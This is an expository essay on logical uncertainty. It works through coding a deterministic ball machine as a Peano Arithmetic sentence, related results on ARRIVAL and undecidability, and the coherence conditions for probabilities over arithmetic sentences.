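# Assigning probabilities to sentences of Peano Arithmetic as a model of logical uncertainty

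## What is logical uncertainty, and what does the machine in the box show?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, and it comes from a shortage of computation. *Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, uses the example of whether the googolth digit of π is odd (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). A method for computing π is in a sense enough to find that digit, but nobody can tell by inspection whether it is odd. A probability of 0.5 seems right, although logic already fixes the answer.

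Most statistics courses deal with uncertainty about facts in the world, such as how a coin landed or which card lies face down. Writers on the subject call this environmental or empirical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from logical uncertainty by what would remove the doubt. The paper describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. If a coin toss out of the observer's sight set the input, the observer cannot work out the output by thinking and has to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the observer has not done the calculation, the uncertainty is logical, because thinking alone can settle it.

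Logicians have mostly approached the subject by asking what probabilities a reasoner should give to the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, recommended starting with this narrower question. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. They used the example of a machine in a box to explain the underlying problem.

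### The black box

The box is closed and has one input chute and two output chutes, called top and bottom. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a long chain of ramps, levers and springs that set one another off to do a simple job. Here the job is to take a ball from the input chute and drop it into one of the output chutes. The machine is deterministic, so its construction and starting position fix where the ball will go.

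One reasoner does not know which machine is in the box, so her uncertainty is environmental. Even with unlimited skill at deduction, she would need to open the lid, because she has nothing to deduce the answer from.

Another reasoner has the full plans. He understands every lever and the physics that moves it, and he could write a computer program that prints 0 if the ball goes to the top chute and 1 if it goes to the bottom. But he lacks the time or memory to follow the plans through to the end. His uncertainty is logical, because he knows how the machine works but not what it will do. His plans include every fact about the machine's construction, and together with the physics he knows, they imply which chute the ball will take.

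He too could learn by dropping in a ball and watching, in which case the machine does the calculation for him. Unlike the woman without the plans, though, he can still make progress by thinking when nobody may touch the box.

Most real cases mix environmental and logical uncertainty. A poker player who cannot see an opponent's cards is environmentally uncertain. If the opponent showed the cards, the player might still not have worked out how often that hand beats his own, and that uncertainty is logical. Soares and Fallenstein say that people are logically uncertain when they try to predict where a plan will lead, what a program will do, or what a new observation implies. They cite the logician Haim Gaifman for the view that almost all practical reasoning is of this kind.

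### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory can represent the uncertainty of the woman without the plans but not that of the man who has them, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she believes. Once such a reasoner learns which machine is in the box, she also knows the chute, however long the chain of levers.

The assumption is easy to miss because it can follow from how the theory sets out its possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets up the theory with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which holds. A reasoner gives each possibility a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and these credences must add up to 1. The credence of a proposition is the sum of the credences of the possibilities in which it is true. A logical truth is true in every possibility, so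 its credence must be 1. Other presentations state this requirement explicitly. Dogramaci (2018), for example, gives as the first axiom of probability that any logical truth has probability 1.

The same thing happens with the box. Suppose the plans of a machine A, together with the physics, imply that the ball goes to the top. Then the list contains no possibility in which A is in the box and the ball goes to the bottom. Every possibility with A in it is also one with "top" in it, so the probability of "top and A" equals the probability of A. The probability of "top" given A is the ratio of the two:

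P(top | A) = P(top and A) / P(A) = P(A) / P(A) = 1.

This calculation gives the same result however hard the deduction is, whether the chain has three levers or three billion.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. A claim that can be proved by mathematics alone follows from any other claim, so this one follows from 1 + 1 = 2. If one claim implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. A perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who follows those laws exactly) must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

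### Two machines and some numbers

Suppose the reasoner knows that the box holds either machine A or machine B, and gives each a probability of 0.5. She has the plans of both and an afternoon to study them. She is a bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory for deduction. By evening she has followed the ball far enough through A to put "top" at 0.9, and far enough through B to put it at 0.3. Her overall probability weights each figure by the chance that the machine in question is the one in the box:

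P(top) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6.

A logically omniscient reasoner with the same plans must use a probability of 0 or 1 for each machine, depending on what that machine would do, rather than 0.9 or 0.3. Because the two machines are equally likely, her overall probability can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, not 0.6.

If someone now lifts the lid and shows that the machine is A, the environmental uncertainty is gone, and the bounded reasoner moves from 0.6 to 0.9. Her remaining 0.1 of doubt is purely logical. To reduce it, she has to trace more of the ball's path, because looking longer at the machine as it stands won't help.

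Her limits also affect what she can learn from evidence. Bloom and Demski point out that Bayesian reasoning needs the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, and to find that, one must know what the hypothesis implies. Suppose the lid stays shut, a ball goes in, and it comes out at the top. The bounded reasoner's new probability for machine A is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. The omniscient reasoner's answer depends on what the machines do:

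| Machine A sends the ball to | Machine B sends the ball to | Omniscient P(top) beforehand | Omniscient P(A) after seeing "top" |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | top | 1 | 0.5 |
| top | bottom | 0.5 | 1 |
| bottom | top | 0.5 | 0 |
| bottom | bottom | 0 | cannot arise |

If A sends the ball to the top and B sends it to the bottom, the bounded reasoner infers too little from what she saw. If both send it to the top, she infers too much, because the ball's exit gave no evidence about which machine is inside and she still moved to 0.75. She updated correctly on the only figures she had, so neither error comes from bad arithmetic.

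That leaves the question of where 0.9 and 0.3 should come from. It would be easy to relax the rules so that a reasoner can ignore an implication until she has proved it, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that several people have proposed versions of this. The relaxed rules still don't determine which probabilities she should hold before then. She could assign "top" a probability of 0.001 for no reason without breaking any of them.

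The 0.9 measures how confident the reasoner is that the ball comes out at the top. That statement is either true or false, because the ball goes wholly into one chute. People sometimes confuse such probabilities with the degrees of truth in fuzzy logic, where a statement such as "the room is warm" can be partly true.

### A little formal arithmetic

To make the question precise, Soares and Fallenstein assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Their main example is the language of Peano Arithmetic.

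A formal language is a fixed set of symbols with rules for combining them that are precise enough for a machine to check whether a string of symbols is well formed. The language of arithmetic has a symbol for zero, a mark for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables that stand for numbers, and logical words such as "not", "and", "for every" and "there is". For example, 0′ stands for one and 0′′ stands for two.

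A well-formed string is a formula. The formula ∃y (y + y = x) means that x is twice some number y, so x is even. It is neither true nor false because x is free, which means that x stands for an unspecified number. A sentence is a formula with no free variables. Replacing x with 0′′′ gives the sentence that three is even, which is false. "For every x, either x or the next number is even" is a true sentence. Every sentence is either true or false of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), even if nobody can tell which.

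Axioms are formulas accepted without proof. Rules of inference let us derive new formulas from ones we already have; for example, a familiar rule lets us derive "ψ" from "φ" and "if φ then ψ". A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line of a proof is a theorem. A program can check a proof without any insight, but finding one may be very hard, and much of logical uncertainty comes from this difference.

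Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets it out, PA begins with seven elementary axioms about the next-number operation, addition and multiplication. To these it adds the principle of induction:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x [φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀x φ(x).

In words, if zero has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for every property that a formula of its language can express. It therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether any given sentence is one of them.

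A system of axioms is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Kurt Gödel showed, in a result that J. Barkley Rosser sharpened in 1936, that no consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic is complete. Gödel's method takes a description of the system and mechanically constructs a sentence that the system can neither prove nor refute. Adding that sentence as a new axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has undecided sentences of its own. The result depends on how much arithmetic the system contains, since a system with only addition and no multiplication can be complete.

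According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, provability is always relative to a system. A sentence that one system can neither prove nor disprove is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom. The theorem therefore does not show that some truths can never be proved in any system, though readers often interpret it that way.

A reasoner who works in PA may be unsure of a sentence because she hasn't had time to find a proof or disproof, or because PA is incomplete and has neither. The ball in the box involves only lack of time. A run of the machine that ends with the ball in a chute is a finite calculation, and with enough time she can carry out any finite calculation step by step in PA.

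### The proposal and its three claims

Soares and Fallenstein make the proposal in section 2.3 of MIRI's technical agenda, published as a technical report in 2014, and in a longer companion report, "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty". MIRI's January 2015 notice, *New report*, presented the companion report as the third of six behind the agenda. In the companion report's abstract, Soares and Fallenstein describe a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs, and they concede that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists". They wanted such a theory for the design of reliable artificial reasoners. They credit early work on the restricted problem to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Gaifman in 1964.

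A reasoner who gives some probability to each chute must consider a case where a deterministic machine does something it cannot do. One would then have to say what these "impossible possibilities" are, and how much probability each should get before any deduction begins. Soares and Fallenstein judge this problem difficult to approach in full generality, so they turn to sentences of arithmetic, where the questions at least become mathematical.

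They make three claims in favor of the restriction. One is that arithmetic can still express the box example, because there is a sentence of arithmetic, TOP for short, that is true if and only if the machine drops the ball into the top chute. One can check this mathematical claim by constructing the sentence.

They also hold that a reasoner who starts with rough probabilities over sentences and improves them by deduction already faces the whole problem "in miniature". Someone could accept that TOP exists and still reject this judgement about what the problem consists of. For instance, a person deciding whether to trust a bridge may never put the question into anything like a formal sentence.

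They also caution that it is unclear how far the formalism captures the logically uncertain reasoning a realistic agent would use, and they recommend the study of sentences only as "a useful starting point".

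## How can a sentence of arithmetic say where the ball comes out?

The language of arithmetic has no words for balls, levers or chutes. Soares and Fallenstein assert that it can nevertheless express the box example, but they do not construct the sentence. Methods that Kurt Gödel developed in the 1930s are enough to construct it. We describe the machine as a list of configurations, with a fixed rule that leads from each to the next, and number the configurations. We then encode a run of the machine as two numbers and write, in symbols, that some run from the start ends with the ball in the top chute.

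### A machine made of flaps

The flap machine, a simple example, has an inlet at the top and a row of n gates below it. Each gate has two positions, 0 and 1, and starts at 0. When the ball reaches a gate at 0, the gate flips to 1 and a lift carries the ball back to the inlet. If the gate is at 1, it flips to 0 and lets the ball through to the next gate. An outlet flap below the last gate guides the ball into the top or bottom chute. The flap starts at "bottom" and flips each time the lift carries the ball up.

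With two gates, the ball needs four drops from the inlet:

| Drop | Gates before | What the ball does | Gates after | Outlet flap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | first gate sends it back | 1, 0 | top |
| 2 | 1, 0 | passes the first gate, second sends it back | 0, 1 | bottom |
| 3 | 0, 1 | first gate sends it back | 1, 1 | top |
| 4 | 1, 1 | passes both gates and leaves at the top | 0, 0 | top |

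The gates count the drops in binary, with the first gate as the units digit.

### From configurations to numbers

A configuration includes everything about the machine at one moment that affects what happens next. For the flap machine just before a drop, that means the positions of the gates and the outlet flap. In two more configurations, the ball is at rest in a chute. One drop counts as one step.

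With a single gate, only three configurations occur. Let 0 stand for the start (gate at 0, flap at "bottom"), 1 for the machine after one lift (gate at 1, flap at "top"), and 2 for the ball in the top chute. The next-step rule is then a short formula:

Step(x, y): (x = 0 ∧ y = 1) ∨ (x = 1 ∧ y = 2).

To choose this numbering, we had to follow the run and leave out the configurations it never reaches. For a longer machine we want a numbering that anyone can write down from the plans alone. Let c be the number that the gates show in binary, from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The code of the configuration is c if the flap is at "bottom" and c + 2ⁿ if it is at "top". The code 2ⁿ⁺¹ stands for the ball in the top chute, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 for the ball in the bottom chute. Each drop adds 1 to c and flips the flap, unless every gate is at 1, in which case the ball leaves. The rule has four cases:

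| Present code x | Next code y |
|---|---|
| x < 2ⁿ − 1 | x + 1 + 2ⁿ |
| x = 2ⁿ − 1 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 (bottom chute) |
| 2ⁿ ≤ x < 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | x + 1 − 2ⁿ |
| x = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ (top chute) |

There are four cases whether the machine has one gate or sixty. The language has no symbol for powers, but we can write 2⁶⁰ as a product of sixty twos, so the formula stays short. For one gate, this numbering turns the run 0, 1, 2 into 0, 3, 4. Either numbering works, as long as Step uses the same numbers.

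### Packing a run into two numbers

A run is now a list of codes, but a variable in the language of arithmetic stands for a single number. We also can't use one variable for each step, because we may not know how many steps the run takes.

Gödel solved this with a function that extracts a list of any length from just two numbers. His beta function is

β(a, b, i) = the remainder of a on division by 1 + (i + 1)b.

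As i runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, the divisor changes, and so does the remainder. The pair a, b codes the list of those remainders.

The pair a = 287, b = 6 codes the run 0, 1, 2 of the one-gate machine. The divisors are 1 + 6 = 7, 1 + 12 = 13 and 1 + 18 = 19, and

- 287 = 41 × 7 + 0
- 287 = 22 × 13 + 1
- 287 = 15 × 19 + 2

We can find 287 without guessing. The number 14 leaves 0 on division by 7 and 1 on division by 13. Adding 91, which is 7 × 13, changes neither remainder. The numbers 14, 105, 196 and 287 leave 14, 10, 6 and 2 on division by 19, so 287 has all three remainders we need.

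The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that such a search succeeds for a list of any length, provided that no two divisors share a factor larger than 1. This holds if b is a multiple of every whole number up to the number of steps and is at least as large as the largest code. Suppose some prime p divided two of the divisors, 1 + (i + 1)b and 1 + (j + 1)b. Then p would divide their difference, (i − j)b. It cannot divide b, because then it would also divide 1, so it must divide i − j. But i − j is no larger than the number of steps, so b is a multiple of i − j. Then p divides b, which is a contradiction.

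### Writing TOP

The beta function is not itself a symbol of the language, but we can define it with addition and multiplication. "β(a, b, i) = r" abbreviates

∃q [a = q × (1 + (i + 1) × b) + r] ∧ r < 1 + (i + 1) × b.

In turn, u < v abbreviates ∃z (u + z′ = v), where z′ is the number after z. With *start* for the code of the first configuration and *top* for the code of the ball in the top chute, the sentence is:

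TOP: ∃a ∃b ∃t [ β(a, b, 0) = *start* ∧ ∀i (i < t → Step(β(a, b, i), β(a, b, i + 1))) ∧ β(a, b, t) = *top* ].

In words, there are numbers a, b and t such that the list coded by a and b begins with the starting configuration, follows the machine's rule for t steps, and ends with the ball in the top chute. Every variable belongs to a "there is" or a "for every", so TOP is a sentence. TOP is true for the one-gate machine because a = 287, b = 6 and t = 2 meet all the conditions.

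The requirement that a sentence be true if and only if the ball lands in the top chute is weaker than it seems. If the ball does land there, 0 = 0 meets the requirement, but anyone who picked 0 = 0 for this reason would have had to know the outcome first. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, give a similar warning about physical systems that carry out computations. Someone could find out whether a computation ever stops, then build a billiard table whose walls send the ball one way if it does and another way if it doesn't. The table would give the right answer without the ball having computed anything. They therefore require the system to reproduce the computation step by step, from a starting point that a program can write down exactly in finite time. TOP meets the same standard because a program can write it from the plans without tracing the ball,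 and each step of the coded list corresponds to a step of the machine.

### A short description and a long run

The n-gate ball leaves on drop number 2ⁿ. It reaches the first gate 2ⁿ times, the second half as often, and so on down to the last gate, which it reaches twice. Together that makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 gate passages. At one passage a second, the times are:

| Gates | Drops | Gate passages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
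| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 34 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 2.15 billion | 68 years |
| 60 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | about 2.31 × 10¹⁸ | 73 billion years |

The plans for sixty gates fit on a page, and so does TOP. But a pair a, b that codes the run would be too long to write out. If we choose b as above, a has more than a billion billion digits.

We can work out where the ball goes without waiting 73 billion years. After k lifts, the gates show k in binary and the outlet flap has flipped k times. The ball leaves the first time it is dropped with every gate at 1, which happens after 2ⁿ − 1 lifts. That number is odd for every n, so the flap, which started at "bottom", is now at "top", and the ball comes out at the top.

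A reasoner who has the plans but has not noticed the pattern may reasonably be unsure. She could simulate the first few drops and see the flap change sides each time, but learn little about the last drop. Once she notices that the gates act as a counter, a minute's thought removes her uncertainty. The machine's running time is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to predict.

### Gates wired in any order

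The shortcut works because the gates stand in a row. If the tracks led from gate to gate in arbitrary loops, there might be no visible pattern. Computer scientists have studied a very similar problem under the name ARRIVAL. Dohrau, Gärtner and colleagues (2016) posed it in *ARRIVAL* using a toy railway, where a train starts at a fixed origin and runs over switches. Each switch has two outgoing tracks and sends the train down them alternately. The problem is to decide whether the train ever reaches a given destination.

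The gates of the flap machine are switches of this kind. Dohrau and colleagues illustrate a slow run with a railway that counts in binary from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The outlet flap doesn't fit the rules of ARRIVAL, because the lift flips it from a distance, while a switch in ARRIVAL changes only when the train runs over it. The original problem also asks whether the train arrives at all, while the box has two exits. Gärtner, Haslebacher and Hoang (2021), in *A Subexponential Algorithm for ARRIVAL*, use an equivalent version with two destinations, in which the train always reaches one of them. They prove an upper limit on the number of moves. For n switches in a row, the limit is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2, which is also the number of gate passages in the flap machine.

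Simulation always settles the question eventually. A railway with n switches has at most n · 2ⁿ configurations, because the train can be at n places and each switch has two positions. If the train has not arrived after that many moves, some configuration has repeated, so the train will go round forever.

Dohrau and colleagues also showed that the answer, whichever it is, has a short proof. To prove that the train arrives, one labels each track with the number of times the train uses it. A checker then tests two things. Except at the start and the end, the numbers on the tracks into each switch must have the same total as the numbers on the tracks out of it. And at each switch, the track that the train takes first must have the same number as the other track or one more. If any set of numbers passes both tests, the train arrives. For sixty gates in a row, this takes 120 numbers with at most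 18 digits each, while the full record of the run would have over a billion billion entries. If the train never arrives, it must eventually reach a place from which no route leads to the destination, and a similar set of numbers proves that.

Such a proof shows that the ball leaves the box, but not which chute it takes. With one gate, the ball goes back once and out once, but the numbers "back twice, out once" also pass both tests. One lift puts the outlet flap at "top", while two would put it at "bottom". Finding the chute therefore requires the true counts, which Dohrau and colleagues proved are the smallest numbers that pass the tests.

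Before 2021, the best methods for finding such a proof took time that grew roughly like 2 to the power n/3. Gärtner and colleagues reduced the exponent to about the square root of n, up to a logarithmic factor. They pick a small set of switches, guess how many times the train leaves each, and check whether it would arrive at each as often as it leaves. A later paper, also called *ARRIVAL* (Haslebacher, 2025), turns the problem into a search for a point that a certain function barely moves, and suggests that this could lead to better algorithms.

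Fan and Kim (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for ARRIVAL*, build on that idea and claim to have solved the problem. They first pretend that each switch splits its traffic exactly in half, which turns the railway into a system of linear equations. They then test the solution against the real, alternating switches. Where it fails, they restore the exact alternation, but only for the short stretch of passages in which the current solution lies. They prove that this takes at most n rounds of correction, however long the train runs, and that the total number of arithmetic operations grows at most in proportion to n⁵. The paper is a new preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

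If Fan and Kim are right, their result also covers the outlet flap. Their algorithm returns the exact number of departures from each switch whenever every switch has a route to an exit. From those counts one can work out how many times the lift ran, and if that number is odd, the ball comes out of the top chute. One could then quickly predict the outcome of even a tangled flap machine that would run for a million years.

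The result would not carry over to machines with other parts. *Trains, Games, and Complexity* (2020) considers railways with other types of switch, whose behavior may depend on where the train enters. With some of these switches, a single train can act as a general computer with limited memory. Predicting the train is then at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and most researchers expect that no fast general method exists for problems this hard. A Rube Goldberg machine could contain parts like these.

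### Why Peano Arithmetic settles the question

PA leaves some sentences undecided, but TOP is not one of them if the ball is certain to leave the machine.

Suppose the ball leaves at the top. Then suitable numbers a, b and t exist, and PA can verify them by plain calculation. Its axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. From these, 2 + 1 = 3 follows in two moves:

0′′ + 0′ = (0′′ + 0)′ = 0′′′.

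Multiplication works the same way, by repeated addition. For the one-gate machine, PA proves the three divisions of 287 shown above and proves that the rule leads from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. The phrase "for every i less than t" leaves only these two cases to check, because PA proves that a number less than 2 is either 0 or 1. These facts imply that numbers of the required kind exist, so TOP follows.

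The same argument shows that PA proves any true sentence that begins with "there are numbers such that" and continues with a condition that a finite calculation can check. Logicians call sentences of this form Σ₁ sentences. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes this result in terms of programs. PA proves the output of any computation that finishes, and the record of the computation serves as the proof. So if the ball comes out at the top, any assignment that gives PA's theorems probability 1 must also give TOP probability 1.

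A proof of this kind is as long as the run and uses only PA's elementary axioms, without induction. With induction, PA can also carry out the shorter argument about sixty gates, which proves that after any number k of lifts, up to 2⁶⁰ − 1, the gates show k and the flap is at "top" exactly when k is odd. That proof has a manageable length, though a reasoner still has to find it.

Suppose the ball leaves at the bottom. Then TOP is false, and to refute it PA has to prove that no numbers a, b and t work, however large. A proof cannot check infinitely many numbers one by one, but the machine is deterministic, so every list that starts correctly and follows the rule must agree with the actual run.

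If the one-gate machine instead starts with its outlet flap at "top", the single lift moves the flap to "bottom", and the ball ends in the bottom chute. Give that final configuration the code 3, so that the run is 0, 1, 3. No a, b and t can make the coded list end in 2. If t is 0, the list ends in 0, if t is 1, the rule forces it to end in 1, and if t is 2, it has to end in 3. If t is larger, the list would need a further step from 3, but the rule has no step for a ball already in a chute. PA can reproduce each line of this argument. For a longer machine, the proof has more cases, but still finitely many.

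### If the ball may never come out

Some machines never release the ball. If such a machine has finitely many configurations, it eventually repeats one and then loops forever. TOP is then false, and PA can prove this too, because it can show by induction that every step of the run stays among the configurations already visited, none of which has the ball in the top chute.

The situation changes if the machine has unlimited memory. The usual model is the Turing machine, which has a finite set of internal states and an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one cell, then follows a fixed table to write a symbol, move one cell left or right, and change its state. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape.

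Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do this. Then we could write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. If that program stops, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. Given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

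We can still write TOP for a machine with unlimited memory, if we let "the ball reaches the top chute" mean that the computation stops. The code of a configuration can be any number, since the tape may grow without limit. If TOP is true, PA still proves it from the finite record of the run. But if the ball never comes out, PA may not be able to refute TOP.

To see why, suppose PA is consistent and refutes TOP for every machine whose ball never comes out. A program could then run any given machine while searching PA's proofs for a refutation of TOP. Eventually, either the ball would come out or the program would find a refutation. A refutation would show that the ball never comes out, because PA proves TOP whenever TOP is true, and a consistent PA cannot also refute it. The program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So if PA is consistent, there are machines whose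 ball goes round forever although PA cannot prove that it does.

PA can prove that some machines run forever. For example, a flap machine with an endless row of gates lifts its ball forever, and PA can prove this by induction because only finitely many gates are at 1 at any time. Turing's theorem rules out a method that can tell, for every machine, whether it runs forever. The resulting uncertainty differs from that of the man with the plans of the box, who lacks only time.

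### What the coding leaves out of a real machine

A physical gate swings through a continuous range of angles, at some speed, and it may stick. We ignored all of this when we coded the gate as 0 or 1. We also assumed that the next-step rule holds without exception, that the machine's parts do not wear, and that nobody bumps into the box. TOP is true exactly when the ball lands at the top in the machine as the plans describe it. Whether the physical machine behaves that way is an empirical question that no proof in PA can answer.

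For many machines the simplification does little harm. If a spring snaps the gate to one side or the other, small errors in its position disappear before the next passage, and only those two positions matter. Where the parts move more freely, we could divide positions and speeds into a fine grid and compute with the nearest grid points. This works as long as the rounding errors stay small. A ball that balances on the edge of a lever may fall either way, and then a slightly different grid can change which chute we compute.

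Miranda and Ramos studied an extreme case, in which a single point-sized ball moves without friction inside fixed walls and bounces off them at the same angle it arrives. Work since the early 1990s had suggested that such a system could act as a universal computer in three dimensions, or with additions such as many balls or moving walls. Miranda and Ramos proved that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls can also act as a universal computer.

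Their construction stores the whole memory of a Turing machine in the exact place where the ball crosses a line segment. The symbols on the tape, each 0 or 1, become the base-three digits of a number, with each 1 changed to a 2. For example, a tape with a single 1 in its central cell becomes 2/3. The segment has a separate slot for each position the machine could occupy on the tape, and the number is scaled down to fit inside the slot for the machine's current position. Parabolic walls move the ball to the neighboring slot to represent a move along the tape. A finely rippled wall sends the ball into one corridor or another, depending on which symbol the machine reads.

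If the table is based on a universal machine, the undecidability of the halting problem implies that no algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether the ball will ever reach a given region of the table. No algorithm can tell in general whether the path repeats itself, either. If we cut the top chute into the wall where finished computations arrive, no algorithm can decide TOP for every starting point, even though the box contains only one ball and some fixed walls.

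That result depends on exact positions. The slots shrink by a factor of three with each cell away from the center of the machine's tape. If the segment were a meter wide, the slot for the twentieth cell would be about 10⁻¹⁰ meters wide, roughly the size of an atom, and the whole contents of the tape would have to fit inside it. The rippled walls also need infinitely many ripples. No one could build such a table, and a ball made of atoms doesn't have a position that precise.

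Miranda and Ramos argue that their result extends beyond ideal hard walls, because billiards are a limiting case of smooth systems in which the force near the wall gets steeper. This answers an objection about the walls, but the unlimited memory still comes from the endless digits of the ball's position. If we describe the ball only to a fixed precision, inside a closed box, with a definite rule for its next step, it has finitely many configurations, and PA can settle where it goes.

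## What makes probabilities over sentences consistent?

A reasoner can assign a probability, P(TOP), to the sentence TOP, and can do the same for every other sentence of arithmetic. Logicians call this assignment coherent if its probabilities respect every logical relation between the sentences. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherence as consistency extended from theories to probabilities.

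### The conditions

An assignment gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent with PA if it meets two conditions:

1. P(A) = 1 whenever PA proves A, and P(A) = 0 whenever PA proves "not A".
2. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), for any sentences A and B.

The second condition splits the probability of A between the case where B is true and the case where B is false. We also treat "A and B" and "B and A" as the same sentence, although they are different strings of symbols. Without this convention, nothing would connect the probability of a string that begins with A to that of a string that begins with B.

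The conditions imply several familiar laws, including that sentences PA proves equivalent have equal probability. Suppose PA proves that A and B are equivalent. Then PA refutes "A and not B", which therefore has probability 0, and the second condition reduces to P(A) = P(A and B). The same argument with A and B exchanged gives P(B) = P(B and A), so P(A) = P(B).

Now let T be any theorem. Splitting T by A gives

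1 = P(T) = P(T and A) + P(T and not A) = P(A) + P(not A).

The last step holds because "T and A" is equivalent to A when T is a theorem, and likewise for "not A".

Finally, suppose PA proves "if A then B". It refutes "A and not B", so P(A) = P(A and B), while

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

A consequence is therefore at least as probable as whatever implies it.

Other writers start from different conditions and reach the same assignments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) requires that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true. *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* requires the probabilities of a list of sentences to add up to 1 whenever the theory proves that exactly one of them is true. Philosophers often defend rules like these by arguing that someone whose odds break them would accept a set of bets that loses money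 whatever happens.

### Two sentences and four cases

For the flap machine with sixty gates, let ODD be the sentence that the lift carries the ball up an odd number of times before the ball leaves. TOP and ODD can each be true or false, which makes four cases. A reasoner who has used only the rules for "and", "or" and "not" can spread her probability over the four cases however she likes. The third column of the table shows one way.

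| TOP | ODD | Using only "and", "or" and "not" | After she notices that TOP and ODD are equivalent | After every deduction in PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 |
| true | false | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| false | false | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |

The probability of TOP is the sum of the rows where TOP is true. At first P(TOP) = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 and P(ODD) = 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. Then she notices that the outlet flap starts at "bottom" and flips at every lift, so TOP is true exactly when ODD is. The two middle rows drop to 0. If she keeps the three-to-one ratio between the other two rows, both sentences now have probability 0.75. She then deduces that the number of lifts is odd, so the top row has probability 1.

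She could not have filled in the third column from P(TOP) and P(ODD) alone. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, give the limits within which the probability of a conjunction must lie:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

If two sentences have probabilities 0.55 and 0.75, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.30 to 0.55. Hosni and Landes credit the exact limits to Maurice Fréchet in 1935 and the idea behind them to George Boole. They also explain why no formula can calculate a single value from the two probabilities alone. If P(A) = 0.5, then P(not A) = 0.5 as well, so "A and A" and "A and not A" both join two sentences of probability 0.5. Yet the first conjunction has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.

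To picture these conditions geometrically, we can treat P(TOP), P(ODD) and P(TOP and ODD) as the coordinates of a point in space. The points that satisfy the rules for "and", "or" and "not" fill a tetrahedron whose four corners are the four cases in the table. If the reasoner also respects the equivalence of TOP and ODD, only one edge remains, and if it respects every deduction in PA, only one corner remains. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe the faces of the corresponding solid for any finite set of events. One of their applications is combining conflicting expert forecasts into a single coherent forecast.

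### From cases to complete theories

A complete theory is like a row of the table that settles every sentence of the language instead of just two. It is a consistent set that contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. A coherent assignment is equivalent to a probability distribution over complete theories, a result that goes back to Łoś's *On the axiomatic treatment of probability* (1955) and Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). If the assignment is coherent with PA, the distribution is over complete theories that contain PA's axioms. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the theories that contain it, just as P(TOP) was the sum of the probabilities of two rows.

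Any such distribution produces a coherent assignment. Every theorem of PA belongs to all the theories, so it gets probability 1. A theory that contains A also contains exactly one of B and "not B", so the second condition holds too.

For the other direction, we start with a coherent assignment and use it to build a complete theory at random. We list all the sentences of arithmetic in some order, which is possible because each is a finite string of symbols. We put the first sentence into the theory with the probability that P gives it, and otherwise put in its negation. At each later sentence φ we do the same, with the probability

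P(φ and the choices so far) / P(the choices so far).

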